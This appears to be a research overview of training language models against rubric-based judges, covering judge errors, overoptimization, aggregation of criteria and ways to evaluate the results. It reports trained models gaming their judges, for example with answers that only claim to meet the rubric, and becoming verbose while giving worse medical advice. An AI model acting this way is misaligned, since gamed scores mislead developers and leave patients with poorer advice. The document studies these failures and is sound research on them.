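| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why a doctor checks kidney function before prescribing metformin | "Your doctor will check your kidneys first." |
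| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | "Ibuprofen can affect your heart and circulation." |

In the first kind, the answer usually meets one of two requirements and misses the other. This pattern makes up 32.9% of all cases, even though the judge's instructions require an answer to meet every part of a criterion. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by splitting the criterion in two.

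The second kind is harder to prevent. In the metformin example, a knowledgeable reader can supply the missing reason, and so can a language model. The judge has to check only what the patient can read in the answer, without filling gaps from its own knowledge. With loose matching, the judge credits an answer that is on the right subject but doesn't make the required claim, or makes only a related one. A model trained with such a judge can earn points by mentioning many topics without making specific claims about them.

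GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. They may be right, but the method would tend to produce a similar mix anyway, because the same two models described and sorted every case. The instructions also told GPT-5.4 to begin each sentence with "The verifier failed because it". If the training judge was right and the reference judges were wrong, the table still counted the case as the training judge's failure.

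### The same pattern with other models

*Rubric Dropout* found a similar divergence with a newer model and a different reference judge. It trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The paper used Claude Sonnet only for evaluation because it costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

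At first, the scores given by both judges rose. Claude Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Claude Sonnet's score fell much further when training used science prompts and testing used ResearchQA, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini was awarding about 95% of the available points on the training prompts, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have had no reason to stop.

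*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, described this kind of curve for reward models in 2023, before anyone trained language models on rubrics. As a model trained harder against an imperfect reward model, its score on a better "gold" measure rose, peaked and then fell. A judge with a rubric explains its marks, so researchers can see which criteria it gets wrong, but the explanations don't stop the model from exploiting the judge.

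*Rubric Dropout* also tests a remedy, which is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn points every time. All answers in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, leaving out about half the criteria raised the score Claude Sonnet gave the 8B model from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The best score during training hardly changed on HealthBench-Hard (31.2% without dropout, 31.5% with it) and rose by about two points on ResearchQA. The method therefore helps mainly when developers train for too long, and even then it only reduces the decline. With half the criteria removed, the science run still lost 16.4 points from its peak.

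### Answers that only claim to meet the rubric

Some judge errors are far more obvious than misjudging a half-met criterion. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. In the first, the small model imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's predictions for each next word. Both versions then trained on science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

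After 600 steps, the model that had imitated complete answers often described a good answer instead of writing one. When prompted to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that its answer contained the derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric's criteria. Qwen3-32B gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

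The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and found them in 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. They then had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A check then removed credit where the quotation was missing or contained only a heading. The first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions. The second model's average fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

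The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because only 1.7% of that model's answers went through the stricter marking and its average could hardly have moved. The comparison also doesn't show how many points ordinary answers would lose under the same instructions, so some of the first model's loss may reflect the stricter standard. That standard can't explain all of the loss, though, because many of the flagged answers left out the content the prompt asked for.

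The researchers had instructed the larger model not to mention the rubric. They suspect that some of its answers still claimed to comply with it, alongside real content, and that training kept these claims because they were enough to satisfy the judge. In another run, the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score, and the model used a different trick. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with directions to provide an example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Stricter marking lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

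Once a judge accepts a trick every time, it also stops providing useful feedback. By step 600, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers on 41.2% of the first model's prompts. On those prompts, GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from, and a real derivation would have scored no higher than a claim to have written one.

Qwen3-32B could recognize these answers as empty when its instructions described what to look for. Better instructions are an easy fix for a known trick, but someone has to notice the trick first, and a keyword search finds self-praise much more easily than a partly met criterion.

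### A signal that needs no judge

The exploitation rate requires marks from three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues' cheaper alternative is the comparison of answers written with and without the rubric, mentioned earlier as a way to choose a checkpoint. They call it the self-internalization gap and calculate it from ten answers to each of 300 prompts, all written with the rubric in view:

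gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a word or part of a word. If an answer's log-probability averages −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. Since e^−0.4 is about 0.67, a typical token is about two-thirds as likely without the rubric as with it. As the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

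In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing midway, around when the reference judges' score stopped rising. A plausible reason is that the answers that fool GPT-4o-mini differ from the ones the model writes when it can see the criteria and tries to meet them, so learning to fool the judge doesn't narrow the gap.

In the weak medical runs, the gap peaked at the same step as the reference judges' score for the 7B and 14B models, and 75 steps earlier for the 32B model. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the reference judges' score at most 0.13 percentage points below its own peak. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The gap takes little compute to measure and is clearly the better signal for when to stop, although training too long lowered the score only slightly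 in these runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap closing. The reference judges' scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in the weak medical run and between 0.65 and 0.69 in the weak science run, so the gap wasn't closing because those answers were getting worse. Longer answers don't explain it either. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, so if length were the cause, the gap should have closed further in the weak run, but it stalled there.

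The gap doesn't provide an estimate of how many undeserved points the training judge has awarded, so a developer can't use it to correct a test score. The published tests also cover only Qwen2.5 models.

### Marking the same answers again

To correct the score, the developer has reference judges re-mark the existing answers from the base and trained models, using the same rubric and formula. In the earlier example with invented scores, accurate reference judges would reduce the gain from 20 points to 12. Judges from another model family are better, partly because language models may favour answers from their own family.

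Autorubric's second test illustrates why it matters to keep the answers fixed when changing judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had trained their model with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and the gain was 0.039 when the same judge marked the test. To check this result, they generated new answers from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini mark them. The gain shrank to 0.023 (p = 0.243), with scores improving on 25 prompts, getting worse on 18 and staying the same on 38. The trained model scored 0.795 with both judges, so the gain shrank because the base model's score rose from 0.756 to 0.772.

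This is weak evidence that 0.016 of the gain was judge error, because the answers changed along with the judge and 0.016 is about one standard error of the original gain. The choice of checkpoint may also have inflated the first gain, but not the second. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the test can't isolate the judge's effect. Having GPT-5.4-mini mark the 162 original answers would have isolated it.

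Gains can also persist under judges that took no part in training. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. They compared a reward based only on the search results with one that also included a rubric distilled from experts' judgements. A separate model answered the questions from the retrieved passages, and two judges not used in training rated its answers. The judges were given the correct answer but no rubric. When the system used the top three passages, adding the rubric raised the average rating slightly, from 0.743 to about 0.755. The share of questions with the answer among those passages, which can be measured without a judge, also rose, from 71.9% to about 74%.

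Re-marking depends on the accuracy of the reference judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement between human experts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

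GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the reference judges. These results therefore give little reason to assume that it is wrong when it disagrees with them. Three judges rejecting the same criterion is better evidence than one, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. The reference judges agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of marks. That figure comes from different answers and isn't directly comparable with macro-F1, but with agreement that high, all three could share some errors.

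The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had trained against these judges. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge writes answers that partly or nearly meet many criteria, and these are the hardest to mark correctly. The reference judges may therefore be less accurate on its answers than on GPT-4's. A developer could check this by having experts mark a few hundred criteria on the trained model's answers, especially criteria on which the training judge and the reference judges disagree.

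Even if the reference judges made no mistakes, re-marking would not change the criteria. A long answer to the question about vitamin B1 would still score higher than one that only names the disease.

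## When the same criteria decide training and test

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, the rubric error remains. It can come from criteria missing from the rubric or from the weighted sum that combines the marks. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum.

### Including and avoiding

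A criterion can reward an answer for including something, such as the warning signs of a heart attack, or for avoiding something, such as false medical statements. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the RubricHub rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and avoidance criteria 8.6%, with 1.1% left unsorted. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead someone. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance.

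The researchers then compared the base model with the last checkpoint of their medical run with the strong judge.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Adds a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
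| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All inclusion criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores on the disclaimer criteria rose the most. These criteria carry 8.4% of the weight but account for about a fifth of the total gain, as one would expect if training starts with whatever is easiest to add. The decline on the avoidance criteria lowered the total score by only about 0.2 points out of 100, so training put little pressure on the model to correct it.

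Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Hard prompts tend to have both low scores and many errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes go together by comparing answers to the same prompt across eight checkpoints. Answers that met more inclusion criteria were usually longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained somewhat more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not change (−0.01). The model seems to make more errors because its answers contain more claims.

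This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Length and inclusion scores both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Answers to HealthBench prompts showed a milder version of the same pattern, growing from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The smaller increase doesn't show that a more balanced rubric protects a model, because the model that wrote these answers had also trained on RubricHub. An experiment would have to change the rubrics used in training, for example by adding avoidance criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work.

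### Higher coverage, worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes experiments of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with the usual weighted sum as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave its HealthBench answers two scores. Coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which many conversations share. These criteria assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

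Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell sharply in all three runs. It also fell in the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints to see when the drop occurred. Most of it came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness on 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9. By step 300 it had reached 23.8.

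One user in the test writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that the reply met neither of the two physician criteria for this conversation, though a few sentences could satisfy both. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second requires it either to ask for details that would show whether this is an emergency, or to explain what to do in each likely case.

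A judge that is too strict or too lenient overall can't explain why one score rose while the other fell on the same answers. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite accepted physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of cases for the base model and about 45% for the trained model. The paper interprets this as leniency by Doubao-lite, which is plausible because training exploits a judge's errors. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro could also be too harsh on very long answers.

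Physicians have not marked the trained model's answers, so the question remains open. On the HealthBench answers physicians did mark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks agreed with theirs slightly less than the physicians' marks agreed with one another (balanced accuracy of 0.62 against 0.65). It did worst on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size.

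### What the weighted sum pays for

The paper calls it compensation when points from easy criteria make up for missing the one that matters, as they did for answer B in the chest-pain example. The table adds to the earlier results from editing the base model's answers before any training. It gives the change in reward, in points out of 100, under three ways of aggregating the same criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | One overall grade |
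|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects are additive, a model that deletes its key recommendation and names one extra item has a net gain of more than 6 points under the weighted sum. A needless test loses no points because no criterion penalizes it. When the researchers also added correct, relevant material that no criterion required, the weighted sum rose by 22.7 points.

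Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score very little in all three columns. This is a problem for the idea that grouping fixes compensation, since grouping is supposed to make the important criterion count. The drop is probably small because the base model's answers already fail most groups, and deleting the recommendation can't lower the score for a group that has already failed.

Grouping the criteria would change the scores of the chest-pain answers. One all-or-nothing group, worth 9 points, could contain "urges emergency care" and "avoids a needless test", and another, worth 5, could contain "names the warning signs" and "adds a disclaimer". Answer A, which calls for an ambulance, would still score 9/14, but answer B, which never does, would drop from 9/14 to 5/14. Answer D, which contains nothing useful, would drop from 4/14 to 0.

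The result depends on who groups the criteria. If emergency care goes with the warning signs instead, and the disclaimer with the needless test, answer A scores 0 and answer B scores 6/14, so the worse answer wins even though the criteria and their weights are the same.

In general, if an answer meets each criterion independently with some probability, raising the probability of criterion i changes the expected score at this rate:

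rate = (group's share of the total weight) × (product of the probabilities of the other criteria in the group)

Even an easy criterion, such as a disclaimer, therefore earns a lot when it is the last one missing from its group.

### Changing one thing at a time

The paper's most useful experiments change only one part of the training. In the table, each row for a trained model is an average over three runs of Qwen3-4B, graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

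| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, weak KL penalty | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
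| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Length is the obvious possible cause, but halving the limit made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. The paper concludes that length is not the cause. This control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's. Among the models whose average answer length the paper lists, all those under 5,000 characters scored above 41 on appropriateness, while only one with longer answers did. Shortening long answers clearly isn't enough, but nobody has tested this reward on a model whose answers are kept to their original length.

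A KL penalty lowers the reward when a model's predictions move away from those of the base model. A weak penalty did not improve appropriateness, while a strong one restored most of it, but mainly by preventing the model from learning. With the strong penalty, coverage ended less than 2 points above the base model's.

For the run with new weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicates and formatting no weight, and made needless tests count against the answer. Appropriateness did not improve. This result is useful because many developers would probably try reweighting first. The score was still a sum of separately marked criteria.

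To test whether the training data might also be causing the harm, the researchers trained a model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, without reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, from the base model's 54.1. Choosing good answers by their rubric score evidently does much less harm than training a model for hundreds of steps to raise that score. The comparison is imperfect because a better model may have written the answers. Imitation also had drawbacks, with the 8B version losing 12 points on the science exam GPQA-Diamond.

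Changing how the criteria were aggregated did help, and the model continued to learn. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Replacing the separate marks with one overall grade from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that their implicit aggregation did better overall.

The paper's own method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each rubric as two to five groups of criteria. Each group ends with a failure clause, a sentence describing something that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric did about as well as the single grade. Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing marking, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the results. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points alone.

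None of them came close to the base model's 54.1. One reason is that the score is still a sum across groups. For a prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. Recognizing the emergency was worth 59, and discussing possible causes was worth 118. An answer that missed the emergency could therefore earn about three-quarters of the points.

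DeepSeek-V4-Pro both formed the groups and marked the test, which deserves some suspicion. When the researchers had Doubao-lite form the groups instead, appropriateness changed by less than two points, but they did this in only one run.

### Other ways to stop compensation

Several other groups have proposed replacements for the weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gate on essential criteria. If an answer fails one of them, or meets two or more only in part, the whole reward is zero. Meeting extra criteria can therefore raise the reward only for an answer that passes the gate.

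*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses criteria that make sense only if another criterion holds. Using evidence well, for example, deserves little credit if the evidence is false. The method links such criteria in a graph and reduces the credit for a criterion when its precondition probably fails. Suppose the judge gives a 0.9 probability that an answer uses evidence well but only 0.1 that its facts are right. The paper's setting for a strong precondition keeps a fifth of the credit when the precondition fails, so the 0.9 becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

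With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on 500 HealthBench conversations from 56.7 to 62.9. A hard gate, which removes all credit when a precondition fails, lowered it to 54.6. The softer rule may have done better because, under a hard gate, wrongly marking a precondition as failed removes credit that the answer deserved. But Lv and colleagues tested on benchmarks that are themselves scored with rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ordinary weighted sum also raised the HealthBench score, so a higher score on such a test can't show that the model has stopped compensating.

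*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a further problem with judges that give graded scores instead of true or false. Suppose two criteria have the same weight. If meeting the first raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting the second raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds four times as much to the reward, even if the judge ranks every answer correctly.

### Missing criteria or bad addition?

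The grouped run is the best evidence that aggregation is at fault. Its criteria had the same wording and the same gaps as those in the weighted sum, yet it scored 8.9 points higher on appropriateness, so missing criteria can't explain the difference.

They could explain much of what grouping failed to recover. The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, which checks whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person who asked. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. Together, the two remedies recovered about 60% of the loss, a little less than the sum of their separate effects. The simplest reading is that both faults are real and about equally important in medicine.

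The researchers note that the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so part of the improvement may be the kind of contamination that held-out criteria are supposed to prevent. For this reason, they don't count it as part of their method. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long answers. The training judge marked it unmet for 81.7% of answers with extra rubric terms but for only 57.1% of answers with the key sentence deleted, barely more than the 54.0% for the original answers.

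ProRubric draws on both explanations, because a failure clause is in effect a new avoidance criterion. A needless test lowered the score by 1.4 points under grouping with the original wording and by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Changing how marks are added up can do little about a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the same approach by repairing defects in the criteria before training begins.

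Neither explanation works as well outside medicine. The researchers compared subjects using 200 prompts for each and four general criteria: the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids redundancy, and separates what is known from what is uncertain.

| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
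|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science rubrics are shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, and include negative weights. Many of their criteria require a derivation and give no credit for just naming something. Appropriateness still fell, so including some avoidance criteria is not enough to prevent a decline. Changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria also helped little, recovering at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

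It is less clear that the science answers really got worse. Among 100 science prompts examined per run, the share of answers that passed the redundancy criterion fell by about 35 points. That criterion makes up a quarter of the score, so the drop accounts for about 9 of the 12 or 13 points lost on those prompts. The answers handled the main request about as well as before. Someone who wants a thorough explanation might prefer the longer version, and two judges making blind comparisons disagreed about which was better.

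Writing is the hardest case for both explanations. The weighted sum rewards extra material almost as much in writing as in medicine, and the RubricHub rubrics consist of positive criteria in both subjects, yet the writing answers improved. Perhaps someone who asks for a story welcomes more of it, unlike a worried parent with a medical question. The paper leaves the question open. It covers only four subjects, which differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, so the results can't separate the effects of tasks from those of rubrics.

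### Adjusting the score for length

OpenAI has changed how it reports HealthBench results because of a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful. OpenAI now subtracts points for length:

adjusted score = score − k × (length − 2,000)/500

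Length is in characters. The value of k is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its Hard subset, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (a version for clinicians), and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Of the five models in the system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted HealthBench score, 64.2, and its answers averaged 4,222 characters. After adjustment it scored 50.9, the lowest of the five. GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 2,313 characters, went from 58.4 to 56.5. Other developers have adopted the formula. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), applying it lowered KMed-31B's score on HealthBench Hard by about 16 points and moved the model from ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 to behind both.

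The formula would clearly flag the problem with the models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It would lower the base model's score from 26.6 to about 21 and the weighted-sum model's from 32.1 to about −26. These figures are rough because OpenAI estimated the penalty with a different judge and on much shorter answers. But the adjusted scores would also rank the wrong remedy higher. The model trained with half the length limit would score about 2 and ProRubric about −12, although ProRubric's answers were almost 10 points more appropriate. This happens because the formula penalises every character, whether it belongs to a needless list or to advice that the user needs.

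Developers can also aim at the adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several models built for clinical questions and tested on HealthBench Professional. Its developers found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out items the rubric rewards, while above 5,000 characters the length penalty outweighed the gain. They told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never drug doses, score thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the length penalty by about 4.7 points. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, so this isn't necessarily reward hacking. But because the system follows this scoring rule so closely, its score is weaker evidence of how it would do under another rule.

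A length adjustment also does not prevent compensation, since a short answer can miss the key decision and make up the points with easy items. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) combines an adjustment with a stricter rule that gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short it is. The rule prevents compensation only for the errors on the benchmark's list.

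### Criteria kept out of training

Developers can check for a faulty rubric by also scoring the model on held-out criteria, which come from another source and are never used as a reward. The model can't have learned to exploit their particular gaps from its training rewards. If the same judge marks both sets, a rising training score and a falling held-out score suggest that the training rubric is faulty.

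However, having a different author write the held-out criteria is not enough. They also need to measure something different from what the training rubric measures, not just use different wording. Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria, and training used neither, yet coverage rose while appropriateness fell. The criteria for a single conversation list many things to include, much like a RubricHub rubric, so a model that has learned to include more will do well on them. The consensus criteria are about the decision instead.

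The best people to write the test criteria are probably those who see what happens when an answer is bad. For medical questions, that means clinicians who treat patients, and perhaps patients too, since they know whether they would have read an answer to the end. The writers should draft the criteria before seeing the training rubrics, then read some of the trained model's answers before finishing, because faults such as an easily missed referral are hard to imagine in advance. A language model that helped write the training rubrics is a poor choice because it may well leave out the same things again.

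Even good held-out criteria are still a rubric, with gaps, weights and a judge. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the base model scored 54.1 on appropriateness partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the conversation-specific criteria required. A model that always recommends seeing a doctor could do quite well on criteria about safe decisions and still be of little use. An exam with an answer key can cover some of what such criteria miss. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the weighted-sum model scored 62.6, compared with the base model's 65.2, so it had lost little medical knowledge even though its advice had apparently become much worse.

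Held-out criteria can also be too easy. OpenAI's five models all scored between 94 and 97 on the consensus criteria before adjustment, so those criteria can reveal a collapse in performance but can hardly rank strong models. Criteria also stop being held out once a developer uses them to choose a checkpoint or adds something similar to the reward. Writing new ones takes more of the clinicians' time, and each new list covers only the faults its authors thought to include.

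## How a pairwise preference check is carried out

A preference check uses no list of criteria, unlike a test with held-out criteria, which replaces one list with another. The procedure is simple, but some of its details can change the result by more than the difference a developer hopes to measure.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a complete, small-scale check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained four models with a reward that combines a rubric score, a judge's overall rating from 0 to 10 and, where a prompt sets exact requirements such as a word count, the results of small checking programs. For the preference check, they compared one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with its base model on 150 prompts.

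### Drawing the prompts and the answers

The prompts should be a random sample of the requests the developer cares about, and the model should not have trained on them. Weng and colleagues took 50 prompts each from Arena-Hard and two writing tests, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench. Before training, they compared 12,999 candidate training prompts with the test prompts and removed 27 likely copies, all of which matched items in the two writing tests.

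Each model then writes one answer per prompt, with the same settings for randomness and length. Users normally see only one answer, so writing several and keeping the best would measure something else. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Weng and colleagues removed this text in their benchmark tests so that judges saw only what a user would see.

The sample for a preference check has to include bad answers, because filtering them out would hide the errors that the check is supposed to find. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a filter in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, which collected human comparisons of research reports for more than 5,000 questions. They first removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations, then kept the best two for each question. This made sense because they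 were producing training data, and a model learns more from close pairs than from obvious ones.

The developer also removes names, settings and other details that would show which model wrote which answer. This doesn't hide a model's style. If one model's answers are always three times as long as the other's, a human annotator may recognize them after a dozen pairs. A judge model with no memory of earlier pairs can't learn to do this, but it may still favour answers that resemble its own.

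It helps to use several judges, preferably from model families that had no part in training. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B, along with three people who were not experts. Two of the four judge models are related to models used in training, since GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and a smaller Qwen3.5 model gave the rewards. The Qwen judge preferred the trained model on 93 of the 150 prompts, and the other three models did so on 85 to 90, so any bias toward related models is small here.

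### Showing each pair in both orders

Judge models sometimes pick an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs and picks the trained model's answer on 70% of the rest. If the trained model's answer always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 70 + 20 = 76% of the time. If it always comes second, it wins 56%. Randomizing the order removes the advantage to either model, but the average win rate is then 66%, still below the 70% it wins when position doesn't decide the verdict. The developer also can't tell how many verdicts depended on position.

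Showing the judge every pair twice, once in each order, reveals these cases. Weng and colleagues combine the two verdicts as follows.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained model preferred both times | Win |
| Trained model preferred once, tie once | Win |
| Trained model preferred once, base model once | Tie |
| Base model preferred once, tie once | Loss |
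| Base model preferred both times | Loss |

Under this rule, the invented judge's verdicts are 56% wins, 24% losses and 20% ties. Counting each tie as half a win again gives a win rate of 66%, but the developer now knows that a fifth of the verdicts flipped. Dropping the flipped pairs would give 70%, but that assumes they would have split like the others. Flipped pairs are more likely to be close, so counting them as half is safer. Papers should report flips separately from real ties. Weng and colleagues combine the two in their totals, so a reader can't tell how often verdicts flipped.

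Mahmoud and colleagues instead average the judge's grades over the two orders. If answer X gets 6 and Y gets 5 in one order, and X gets 4 and Y gets 6 in the other, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so Y wins. Under the rule in the table, the pair is a tie. Averaging takes into account how strongly the judge preferred each answer, but a preference that depends on the order can still count as a full win.

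People can read a pair with fresh eyes only once, so each annotator sees a single order, chosen at random.

### Ties, win rates and intervals

The usual formula for the win rate counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ties/2) / pairs

Some papers report only the share of outright wins, and others exclude ties. This choice greatly affects Weng and colleagues' results.

| Majority verdict | Wins | Ties | Losses | Outright wins | Ties as half | Ties left out |
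|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four judge models | 95 | 35 | 20 | 63.3% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Three people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 50.7% | 71.0% | 85.4% |

People were less favourable to the trained model than the judge models were by the first two measures, but more favourable by the last. Someone who mistook 50.7% for a win rate would conclude that people saw no difference, although they preferred the trained model almost six times as often as the base model. The ties in the two rows also mean different things, because people chose all of theirs, while some of the judge models' ties are flipped verdicts.

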